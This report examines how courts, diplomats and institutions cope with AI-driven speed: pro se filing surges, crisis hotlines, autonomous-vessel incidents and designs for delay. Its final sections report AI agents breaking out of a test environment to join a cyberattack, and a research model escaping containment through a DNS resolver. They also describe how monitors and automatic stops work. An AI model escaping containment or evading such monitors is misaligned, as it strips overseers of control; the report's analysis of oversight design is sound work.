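| Pro se cases a year | 23,210 (average, 2005–22) | 41,490 (2025) |
| Pro se share of cases | About 11 per cent | 16.8 per cent (2025) |
| File entries in the first 180 days, per pro se case | 16.9 | 23.3 (second quarter of 2025) |
| File entries in the first 180 days, per case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 (second quarter of 2025) |
| Complaints with signs of AI text | 0.1 per cent (2019–22) | 18 per cent (early 2026) |

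The number of cases with lawyers stayed roughly constant. Pro se cases, which people bring without a lawyer, grew mainly in areas where they were already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and hardly at all in specialised areas such as patents. All but six states had more pro se cases in 2025 than in any year before 2023, so a purely local cause is unlikely. *The New Pro Se*, a separate study of about 2.8 million filings, found almost the same rise in the pro se share of plaintiffs, from 11.33 to 16.94 per cent.

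Everyone got access to the new models at once, so Shah and Levy had no unaffected group for comparison and do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. The detector results support that explanation, but they come from a small sample of 200 complaints a year, so the 18 per cent figure for 2026 could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 24 per cent. The archive Shah and Levy used also contains relatively few pro se complaints, so the true share may be higher if people without lawyers use AI more.

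In the second quarter of 2025, pro se cases produced 158 per cent more entries per court than before AI. Entries per case rose by only 38 per cent, so most of the increase came from the number of cases. The 18,280 additional pro se cases in 2025 come to about 27 for each of the 677 authorised federal trial judgeships.

Cases have not become slower, at least in their first six months. Shah and Levy measured the share of cases that finished within 180 days of filing and found it about the same as in 2015–19, for people with and without lawyers. They counted only cases filed at least 180 days before their data ended, because among newer cases only those that ended quickly have a known length.

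Judges may have absorbed the extra work by spending less time on each case, but the data cannot show this. Entries per court began rising only in 2025, so longer cases may still slow down, especially because waits grow steeply once a court nears capacity.

Judges dismissed about 63 per cent of the recent pro se cases that ended within 180 days, compared with 60 per cent before, while settlements rose from about 20 to 23 per cent. According to Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, the study is a hint that AI is helping people reach court without a lawyer. Levy is more doubtful and told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that pro se litigants still very rarely win. But counting only outright wins can understate how well they do, because a settlement can also bring money or a corrected credit record. Because the number of cases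 has nearly doubled and the mix of outcomes is similar, many more people now get a settlement or have their case dismissed.

### Why faster lawyers do not bring faster judgments

AI can find the contradictions in a thousand documents early in a case, a job that took a junior lawyer or paralegal several weeks. Cases still take about as long as before, according to lawyers interviewed for *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases* (Karp, 2026). The judge sets the schedule, and court rules fix many of the deadlines. A defendant in a federal case normally has 21 days to answer a complaint, and a party has 30 days to respond to a request for documents. Lawyers also spend some of the time they save checking AI research for invented cases.

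Suppose a case takes 18 months, and for two of them everyone is waiting for a lawyer to finish drafting. Halving the drafting time shortens the case by one month, or about 6 per cent. Lawyers can also use the saved hours to file more motions, each of which the opponent has to answer and the judge has to decide. The rise in entries per case suggests that some lawyers are doing this.

### Judges who use AI

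Two federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers for the losing side found errors in them. Julien Neals in New Jersey had issued an opinion containing invented quotations in a securities case. Henry Wingate in Mississippi had issued a temporary restraining order against a state law on diversity programmes in schools. The order named people who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity. Both said the drafts had gone out before their usual checks.

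Opposing lawyers caught these mistakes because they had a reason to read every line. A person without a lawyer would be much less likely to notice an invented precedent. When a court issues a restraining order after hearing only one side, no opponent can check the filing until the order is in force.

Interim guidance for the federal courts, issued the same month, allows judges and staff to use AI but cautions them against delegating decisions to it. A California court rule that took effect in September 2025 requires any court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy on accuracy and confidentiality. The EU's AI Act classifies software that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk, so the act's main requirements for such tools now start in December 2027.

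The version of SB 574 that the California Senate passed in January 2026 went further for arbitrators, the private decision-makers whom companies often use instead of courts. It barred them from delegating any part of a decision to generative AI and from relying on AI-generated information outside the case record without telling the parties. It also required lawyers to check AI output before filing it. The ban on delegation matters more in arbitration than in court because the losing side has very limited grounds for appeal. But the ban is hard to enforce, since an arbitrator who adopts an AI draft after a quick glance has still formally made the decision.

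### Ways to speed up the courts

A specialist tribunal saves time because its members do not have to learn the subject for each case, and a legislature can give it a deadline. In 2011 Congress created the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which normally has to decide within a year of agreeing to review a patent, with up to six more months for good cause. To meet the deadline, the board lets each side demand much less evidence from the other than a court would. A similar body for AI could have answered the fair-use question before the industry grew so large, but a newspaper with no right to see training data or chat records would have struggled to prove what the models had copied. Wilf-Townsend suggests regulators' rules, clear safe harbours and outside auditors as other ways to get an early answer.

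Some specialist courts, such as the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, normally hear only from the government. From 2006 that court repeatedly approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. After Snowden revealed the programme, the American Civil Liberties Union sued, and in 2015 an ordinary appeals court that heard both sides found that the law did not authorise the collection. The secret court had ruled quickly, but for years it did so without hearing the argument that the appeals court accepted.

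AI could help clerks with the volume by sorting new cases, spotting missing documents and summarising long files. Karp reports that courts buy technology slowly, so this help may arrive years after the filings. The software could also leave the one good claim out of its summary of a rambling complaint, so that the judge never sees it. If it wrongly marked 1 per cent of the 2025 pro se cases as hopeless, that would affect about 415 people. Courts could reduce the risk by sending the summary to both sides and letting them correct it, which might take a week or two but would preserve each side's chance to be heard.

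Limiting filings would work fastest. Shah and Levy recall that the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions in 2023 when AI-written stories flooded in, but federal courts cannot simply refuse new cases. They could raise the $405 filing fee, require permission from people who have filed many baseless suits, or cap the length and number of motions. A higher fee would keep out poor people's good claims along with their bad ones, and the mix of outcomes has stayed stable, so there is no sign that the new cases are worse than the old.

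Caps on length do less harm, because both sides can still make their case. The Washington judges in the Anthropic case gave each side 15 minutes of argument and limited extra briefs to at most 2,500 words. They heard both sides 71 days after the company filed, but took another four months to rule. Caps are hardest on people without lawyers, who often include every fact because they don't know which ones matter.

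## Diplomacy during and between crises

No court can reliably impose a temporary order on two hostile governments, so diplomats have to persuade each government to wait while they work.

### What diplomats use the time for

AI can speed up some parts of this work much more than others.

| Task | What AI can shorten | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | Comparing satellite images, radar tracks and messages | Asking the other government for its account, and deciding whether to believe it |
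| Consulting allies | Translating and summarising the evidence | Reaching allied leaders and winning their consent |
| Testing offers | Drafting alternatives and listing likely objections | Finding out privately what the other side would accept |
| Retreating without humiliation | Suggesting wording that works in both languages | Persuading a leader to accept it, and preparing the public |

Embassy staff took hours to translate and telegraph Khrushchev's letter in October 1962, whereas software can now translate such a letter in seconds. Somebody still has to check the translation when one phrase could lead to war. On 10 June 1967, near the end of the Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin warned President Johnson that Moscow would take "necessary actions", including military ones, if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. Johnson's advisers checked the Russian text to confirm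 that it mentioned military action. Even with an accurate translation, they had to judge whether Kosygin meant it.

Wording can also give both sides a way out of a dispute. In April 2001 a US reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. The US ambassador's letter that ended the dispute said the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the US plane's landing without permission. Washington could say it had not apologised for the flight, while Chinese officials translated the phrase in words that sounded closer to an apology. Software could have proposed that wording on the first day, but neither government was ready to accept it then.

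*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its future AI. One tool is *audience costs*, the damage to a leader's reputation from breaking a public promise. These costs make a promise easier to believe, but they also make a threat harder to withdraw. A leader who speaks publicly after only an hour's thought may spend weeks looking for a way to back down.

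AI can also create more claims to check. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, warn that fake media could undermine the trust that crisis communication requires. AI itself is also hard to inspect. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors measured neutron emissions to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable measurement can show what an AI system would do in a crisis.

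### Treaties that required a delay

William Jennings Bryan, the US secretary of state from 1913 to 1915, believed that governments would seldom fight over a dispute if they had to wait a year first. He negotiated about 30 treaties on this principle, beginning with El Salvador in August 1913. The parties agreed that any dispute diplomacy had failed to settle would go to a permanent commission of five. Each government chose one of its own citizens and one foreigner, and the two governments chose the fifth member together. The commission had a year to report, and neither side could begin hostilities before it did. Afterwards each government was free to act as it wished.

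The Bryan treaties could not have stopped the First World War, because each one covered only disputes with the United States. Britain and France signed theirs in September 1914, when they were already fighting Germany, and Germany never signed one. After a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, killing 128 Americans, Bryan wanted President Wilson to offer Germany a similar inquiry anyway. Wilson chose a firmer protest, and Bryan resigned.

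The one well-known use of a Bryan commission came in 1992, when the United States and Chile used their 1914 treaty to settle compensation for a 1976 car bombing in Washington. The bombing had killed the exiled Chilean politician Orlando Letelier and his American colleague Ronni Moffitt. The commission decided that Chile should pay about $2.6 million. Nobody expected a war over the case, so it doesn't show whether a year's wait would prevent one.

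The *Covenant of the League of Nations* (1919) extended the idea to the League's members. Under Article 12, they had to submit any dangerous dispute to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and could not go to war until three months after the decision. The Council had six months to report, so the delay could last nine months. A member that went to war too early faced economic sanctions from the others. But if the Council could not agree on a report, members could eventually go to war without breaking the Covenant.

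The League of Nations' best-known success came from moving quickly. Greek troops entered Bulgaria in October 1925 after a border shooting, and Bulgaria appealed to the League. The Council's president immediately telegraphed both governments, and Greece called off an attack on the town of Petrich hours before it was due to start. The Council then gave Greece a few days to withdraw, and later made it pay compensation. Greece was a small country, and Britain, France and Italy all wanted the fighting to stop.

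The waiting period failed against stronger countries. Italian and Ethiopian troops clashed at Walwal, an oasis in Ethiopia, in December 1934. Arbitrators reported on 3 September 1935, and the Covenant barred war for three months after their report. Italy had spent the months since the clash shipping an army to its neighbouring colonies, and it invaded on 3 October. The Council found Italy in breach of Article 12 within days, but the sanctions left out oil, and members lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had conquered Ethiopia.

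A delay helps an attacker if he can go on preparing while his victim waits. Bryan saw this danger, and his first plan also froze each side's military programmes during an inquiry, but most of the treaties left the freeze out. In July 1914, with Russia preparing for war, it would have been hard to persuade Germany to accept a waiting period without a freeze.

By 1939 the Covenant no longer bound Germany, which had left the League in 1933, and the United States had never joined. Hitler also wanted a war with Poland. A cooling-off period works on governments that are angry, frightened or mistaken, but has much less effect on one that has already decided on war. To work, it needs either powerful outsiders who will enforce it or two governments that both hope to avoid war.

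### The Moscow–Washington hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and opened it on 30 August. It was a teleprinter link, not a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other translated. The hotline delivered messages faster but still gave leaders time to consider what they had read. Using text also made it less likely that an interpreter or a tone of voice would mislead them.

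Kosygin was the first to use the hotline in a crisis, on 5 June 1967. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, later recalled learning that the American terminal was in the Pentagon and having to tell the staff to connect it to the White House. Kosygin and Johnson exchanged about 20 messages during the Six-Day War. Johnson used the line to explain why US aircraft had been sent to help the *Liberty*, which is the clearest case of it removing a misunderstanding. Kosygin sent a threat on 10 June, and Johnson answered within about an hour while moving the US fleet closer to Syria. A ceasefire took hold that day.

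Later leaders used the hotline during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. President Carter used it in December 1979 to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but the invasion went ahead. The record suggests a fast channel can correct a false impression, but nobody can say how these crises would have gone without it. Both governments thought it useful enough to add satellite links in the 1970s and a fax connection in the 1980s.

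Kempkey and colleagues credit direct communication, along with decision times of hours, for keeping Cold War proxy conflicts from becoming wars between the great powers. Their judgement is qualitative, and the period had many other restraints, including nuclear weapons. If they are right, a faster channel may not make up for losing the hours leaders had to decide.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

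American and Soviet warships harassed each other throughout the 1960s. In May 1967 Soviet destroyers bumped the USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. Washington proposed talks in 1968, Moscow agreed in 1970, and the two sides first met in October 1971. They signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972.

Its rules covered what captains could see each other do. Ships had to stay far enough apart to avoid collisions, signal their manoeuvres, and not hinder the other side's formations. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights on their bridges. Each side had to give three to five days' notice of exercises that might endanger shipping. After an incident, naval attachés exchanged reports, and officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

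The agreement did not limit weapons or set the minimum distance between ships that the Soviet side had wanted. Negotiators finished within eight months of their first meeting partly because they left out such questions.

US naval officials reported fewer serious incidents afterwards, and the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a "quiet success" in 1985, but Horowitz writes that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly". The annual meetings largely survived the breakdown in relations after the invasion of Afghanistan. The effect of the rules is hard to isolate because the incident counts came from the navies themselves and each government had other reasons to avoid clashes in the 1970s.

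They also did not settle disagreements about where ships could go. In February 1988 two Soviet vessels deliberately bumped the US warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* in waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed as its own. The captains understood each other, but their governments disagreed about the law and settled that question in a separate statement the following year.

### Calls that nobody answered

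The United States and China had agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea. When the aircraft collided near Hainan three years later, the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would not take his calls. Prueher was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew many of China's senior officers.

The United States and China set up a defence telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that such lines had rung for hours in an empty room when Americans tried to use them. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Two months later, North Korea stopped answering South Korea's routine daily calls.

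Some of these silences were probably deliberate, since refusing a call is an easy way to show anger. Others may have occurred because officers needed their superiors' permission to speak. Faster equipment would solve neither problem. Chinese officials have also objected that safety rules make it easier for US forces to operate close to China, comparing the rules to seat belts for speeding drivers.

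A crew that answers a radio call may still not help. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone near the Philippines while the US vessel that had launched it was preparing to recover it. The Americans radioed to ask for it back. The Chinese crew acknowledged the message but left with the drone, which China returned five days later.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

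Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 accord. Governments would share information about the military machine-learning systems they deploy and notify each other of accidents. He thinks it would work best in peacetime, when both sides have a reason to stop an accident from escalating.

Horowitz sees several difficulties. Nobody can tell by watching a vessel how much of its behaviour is autonomous, and it is hard to prove that a software error was genuine. Sharing information about a system could also reveal its abilities or help a rival make its own AI more reliable. Horowitz would start with methods that improve safety without improving performance, as the code locks on nuclear weapons do, but he concedes that nobody yet knows what the AI equivalent would be.

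The 1972 agreement suggests a way to avoid some of these problems, because it regulated how ships behaved without regulating what was inside them. A similar rule could require any uncrewed vessel to keep a set distance from others, display an agreed signal, and stop after a collision. Either navy could check compliance by radar, without seeing the other's software. But the rule would not help them determine why a vessel had broken it.

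### The AI channel between the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on an AI-incident channel at their September 2026 summit in Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

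| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 25–26 September | Both governments announce the AI channel, an AI dialogue and the military memorandum |
| 2–3 November | Officers from both sides meet in Washington to discuss crisis communication |
| 11 November | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents |
| 15 November | Talks on the military memorandum are still going on |
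| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| Mid-December | Leaders due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami |

The early November dates come from Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the military talks, according to Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), a Russian report that relays the *South China Morning Post*.

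Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert. If each side has to decide whether an incident is serious before it sends a warning, that decision could take longer than sending the warning. Companies also run most advanced AI models, so a company would usually have to tell its government about an incident before that government could warn the other.

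After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also described the agreement more narrowly, as covering "major" military operations. The agreement goes further than earlier pledges, which were about nuclear weapons, but the narrower version would exclude the small encounters in which autonomous vessels are most likely to get into trouble.

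### The Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November 2026 for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles for this "Manchester Compact". People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must have good reason to trust that AI serves useful purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

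Britain wants agreement on the Compact during its 2027 G20 presidency. Its AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit, about two weeks after Burnham's announcement. The published principles set no deadline for reporting an incident and do not mention military systems, so for now the Compact would do more to warn governments between crises than to help them during one.

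It also starts from a difficult position. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in early September every G20 member, including China and Russia, backed an American framework favoring existing regulators over new ones. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico article, describes American reservations and a very tight timetable. The G20 has no permanent staff and cannot enforce what its leaders sign.

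Britain has decided to seek an international agreement on AI regulation before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Common rules would spare companies from meeting conflicting ones. But if the talks stall, Britain's law may be delayed until the most reluctant G20 member agrees.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

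Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2014 | First informal meeting of experts |
| December 2016 | Members of the treaty set up a formal group of government experts |
| November 2017 | The group meets for the first time |
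| 2019 | Members adopt 11 guiding principles, none of them binding |
| December 2021 | A review conference ends without a decision to negotiate a treaty |
| December 2023 | The UN General Assembly passes its first resolution on the subject, 152 to 4 |
| December 2024 | The Assembly calls for wider consultations, 166 to 3 |
| May 2025 | Governments hold the consultations in New York |
| November 2026 | Scheduled review conference, and the deadline for the group's proposals |

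The group is instructed to agree by consensus on the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it should be binding. Even if the group succeeded, governments would still have to negotiate a treaty and ratify it. Consensus also lets any government block a text, and Russia, India and the United States have all resisted a binding treaty at some point in the talks.

Meanwhile, both armies in Ukraine have begun using drones that can steer themselves to a target after jamming has cut off the operator. The pacing problem affects treaties as well as laws. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control of AI, and favour confidence-building measures that rely on openness rather than agreed limits. The navies of 1972 settled their rules in eight months because only two governments had to agree and neither had to give up a weapon. The Geneva talks have more than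 a hundred member governments and are about whether to ban some weapons altogether.

### Two autonomous vessels collide

Suppose country A and country B both patrol a disputed strait. At 2:00 a.m. two of their uncrewed vessels collide, and A's begins to sink. By 2:03 A's decision-support system has recommended sending a frigate to guard the wreck, and B's has recommended sending an armed patrol boat to tow it away. Each system then detects the other side's ship moving and raises its estimate of the chance that the collision was deliberate. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University calls this loop "algorithmic anticipation", in which each side reacts to what it predicts the other will do.

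A's frigate is 20 nautical miles from the wreck and sets off at 2:05. At 30 knots, it will be 10 miles away at 2:25 and reach the wreck at 2:45. The speeds below are guesses about how fast each channel could act.

| Channel | Could act by | What the two sides must have agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Rules built into the vessels | 2:00, within seconds | Stop after a collision, hold fire and broadcast a standard signal |
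| Radio between operators or nearby captains | 2:05 | A shared frequency, set phrases, and someone listening for each uncrewed vessel |
| Line between naval duty officers | 2:15 | Staff at both ends day and night, with interpreters and authority to answer |
| Hotline between leaders | 3:00 or later | A working link, and staff who know when to wake the leader |
| AI-incident channel | Unknown | Who runs it, and whether it covers military accidents |
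| Attachés and annual review | Days to months | A duty to exchange records, and a procedure for compensation |
| Waiting-period treaty | Months | A standing commission, and a freeze on military preparations |

The duty officers have ten minutes, from 2:15 to 2:25, to stop the frigate 10 miles away. They can invoke a ceasefire zone in that time, but not negotiate one. If the two navies have already agreed that armed ships will stay at least 10 miles from any such wreck for six hours, one officer can ask for the rule by name and the other can accept. The six hours would work like a short Bryan treaty, including the freeze, and would give both governments time to examine the records and wake their ministers.

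The frigate's distance determines which restraints can work in time. If it were only 5 miles away, it would reach the wreck at 2:15, just as the duty officers made contact, and only the radio and the vessels' own rules could have any effect before then. If either vessel could return fire automatically, only its own rules would work fast enough.

A will probably say that its software failed. B cannot check this, and knows that A would say the same after a deliberate ramming. A can make the explanation more believable by keeping every vessel that runs the same software in port for those six hours, which B can confirm by satellite. Patell and Guest call this a costly signal, because it leaves A with fewer patrols. A could later hand over the sunken vessel's movement log, if the two sides had agreed on a format that left out its secrets.

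Two real incidents suggest that A and B might have more time to respond than their software implies. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea and brought it down. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, and neither side attacked the other. The US Navy also did not fight for its underwater drone in 2016. In both cases people decided how to respond, without a system recommending that they move armed ships within three minutes.

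The United States and China already have part of what A and B would need. In 2014 both navies accepted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea, which sets standard signals and advises against aiming weapons, but it was written for ships with crews. The two countries also have a defence telephone link, but no rule about keeping clear of the wreck.

If B does not answer, A can still stop its frigate at 10 miles and watch whether B's patrol boat does the same. By stopping, A would risk losing the wreck to B, along with whatever B could learn from it. Navies can limit that loss in advance by building vessels that erase their data when they sink, which would make it easier for the frigate's captain to wait.

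## Ways to give institutions enough time

A court, ministry or company about to do something it cannot undo has to weigh how much a delay would improve its decision against what it might lose by waiting. A captain faces the same choice when deciding whether to stop a frigate 10 miles from a wreck, because stopping gains time but risks losing the wreck.

### When waiting is worth its cost

Waiting pays if

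fall in the probability of error × loss from an error > cost of waiting

Suppose an hour of checking costs 5 and cuts the chance of a mistake from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and a mistake would cost 1,000. On average, the hour saves 1 per cent of 1,000, or 10, which is twice what it costs. Changing just one of these assumptions can make the hour cost more than it saves.

| Case | What the hour saves | What it costs | Better choice |
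|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 5 | Wait |
| A second hour, which cuts the chance only from 1 to 0.7 per cent | 3 | 5 | Act |
| Someone could undo most of the damage, so a mistake costs 200 | 2 | 5 | Act, and correct any mistake |
| A 1 per cent chance that a rival strikes first, which would cost 1,000 | 10 | 15 | Act |
| The same chance, but a first strike would cost 300 | 10 | 8 | Wait |

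A government that waits can still attack later, but it cannot undo an attack. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*. In the example, an hour of study is worth 10 only because the government can still change its mind afterwards.

Even a small fear that the rival will strike first can outweigh the benefit of checking. In the example, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the chance of a first strike in that hour exceeds 0.5 per cent. The rival makes the same calculation, so each side's fear gives the other a reason to hurry. Hidden submarines make waiting less dangerous because they reduce the damage a first strike can do.

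Nobody in a crisis knows these probabilities accurately, and the person deciding often does not bear the whole loss. A commander who counts only 300 of the 1,000, because the victims would be foreign civilians, expects delay to save 3 and lose 5, and so acts without waiting. Leaving the calculation to the commander therefore produces too little delay, which is a reason for institutions to require some.

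Institutions can get that time in at least five ways. The time limits below are rough judgements.

| Design | When people deliberate | Shortest decision window it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Required delay | Before the act | Days |
| Limits set in advance | Months or years before | Seconds or less |
| Automatic stop with human restart | After the machine has stopped | Seconds |
| Standing body with expiring powers | Briefly before acting, and at length afterwards | Hours |
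| AI assistance for reviewers | During the review | Minutes |

### Required delay before irreversible acts

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a US law of 1976, requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it. The wait matters because courts find it hard to separate two companies that have already combined their staff and factories. Officials extend the wait in roughly one case in fifty by asking for more information, and they can let other deals through early. The delay is worthwhile only if stopping or changing harmful mergers saves more than delaying the other deals costs. Some companies avoid the wait by keeping deals below the reporting threshold.

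AI has a weaker version of this rule. In June 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary order that asks companies to give the government their most capable models 30 days before release. OpenAI agreed to comply, and critics called the order too weak, according to Yellow's *OpenAI Agrees To Let The Government Test Its AI Before Release*.

A delay before release also comes too late to prevent some harms. Jeremy Kahn (2026) recounts in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that in July thousands of OpenAI's unreleased AI agents broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing them, and that hundreds took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company.

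A delay can also end when a condition is met instead of on a set date. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe, like those used in aviation. A company can't meet this condition by waiting 30 days, but if it judges its own document, it can finish it whenever its schedule requires.

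In Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration*, Oxford undergraduate Anisha Mohammed proposes structured delays for the riskiest military decisions and independent teams to challenge the software's recommendations. She says leaders must be willing to accept the strategic and reputational disadvantages of slowing down. Marwala, in his essay for the United Nations University, calls such measures "deliberate friction" and would also limit how fast military models can retrain on new data without human oversight. He concedes that even a three-second delay can be critical against a hypersonic missile, so mandatory delays suit the decision to start a war much better than the defence of a ship.

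### Limits set in advance

People can take their time deciding a machine's limits if they set them before it has to act. Sam White (2026), of the US Army War College, argues that armed forces are moving towards what he calls "predict-act". Software predicts what an enemy will do and gives the prediction a confidence score. If the score crosses a preset threshold, the system acts without a further human decision. Air-defence systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome already work this way against incoming missiles and rockets, as do some self-steering drones in Ukraine.

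White wants commanders to set the threshold near certainty in a crisis where the facts are unclear and a mistake could start a war, and lower in fast defensive fighting. He also wants inaction or a purely defensive response to be the default when the software is unsure. By the reasoning of Judge Posner's formula for injunctions, the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A threshold of 99 per cent makes sense if a mistaken attack would do 99 times as much harm as a missed threat, and 95 per cent makes sense if it would do 19 times as much. An officer who lowers the threshold from 99 to 95 per cent is therefore giving a mistaken attack about a fifth as much weight, relative to a missed threat, as before.

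The judgement now lies with whoever sets the threshold, who must do so without knowing the facts of the crisis, as happens whenever a government pre-delegates authority. Developers also influence the result. A reader of White's article objected in the comments that a confidence score reflects training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy that institutions chose months or years earlier. If the software reports 99 per cent confidence but is right only 90 per cent of the time, the real ratio is 9, whatever ratio the officer intended.

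A written threshold has an advantage over a split-second decision, because lawyers or a legislative committee can examine it for months. But armed forces will keep most thresholds secret, since an enemy who knew one could stay just below it. An enemy could also feed the sensors false signals to push the score above the threshold. White recommends specialist teams that try to fool their own side's software, and random audits in which staff reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan.

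*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version for military robots. Many governments and campaigners favour *meaningful human control*, in which a person supervises the machine closely enough to understand and stop it. Hepworth and colleagues object that such supervision gives up the machine's speed and fails when an enemy jams the link between them. Under *meaningful human command*, the commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and the machine decides how to carry it out, much as Western armies expect junior officers to do. Devitt, who introduced the term in 2023, had compared the limits to the documents in which patients tell doctors in advance how to treat them.

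Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses the second of three routes and orders the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time. Dust slows the vehicle but adds only 2 to 3 per cent, so it continues. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it has not arrived, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour while the vehicle is partway through it.

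The detour took less than three minutes of a 40-minute journey, against a limit of two, so most human drivers would have done the same. But the order did not say what to do if contact failed, so the people who designed and trained the vehicle had in effect decided that for the commander. A weapon that relaxed its own limits whenever it lost contact would be much more dangerous, because an enemy could trigger this by jamming it. The order should therefore state what to do if contact fails, and for weapons the Pentagon's existing rule of ending the attack is safer.

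### Automatic stops with human restart

Trading resumes automatically after most market halts. In a stricter design, the machine stops by itself but only a person can restart it. OpenAI uses this design for some long tasks. A monitoring program can pause a session if the model seems to be bypassing a limit, and the user then reviews what happened and decides whether to let the model continue.

OpenAI applies stops on a larger scale to its research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure in which detectors read a model's internal activity as it generates text and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in its monitoring. If staff cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected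 to pause the work. Running out of time therefore leads to a pause, whereas an officer approving targets who runs out of time is under pressure to let the strike proceed.

An automatic shutdown failed on 20 September 2026. A research model that was not supposed to have internet access had found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

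OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, now in use, that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Each job must request permission to keep running the model, and the system refuses once staff or monitors have marked the job as stopped. The delay comes from stored permissions that take time to expire, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. Knight Capital's trading limit was not connected in this way to the orders it was supposed to stop.

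Now that stopping is faster, detection is the main source of delay. Even with a 35-second halt, the September escape could have lasted about 15 minutes, because noticing it would have taken most of that time. An agent making two requests a second could send 1,800 in 15 minutes.

Automatic stops cost money even when nothing is wrong. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored, and every false alarm interrupts a job. If reviewers see 200 false stops for each real one, they may begin restarting jobs out of habit. The company could discourage this by requiring a written reason for each restart and by occasionally triggering a test stop that reviewers should leave in place.

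### Standing bodies with expiring powers

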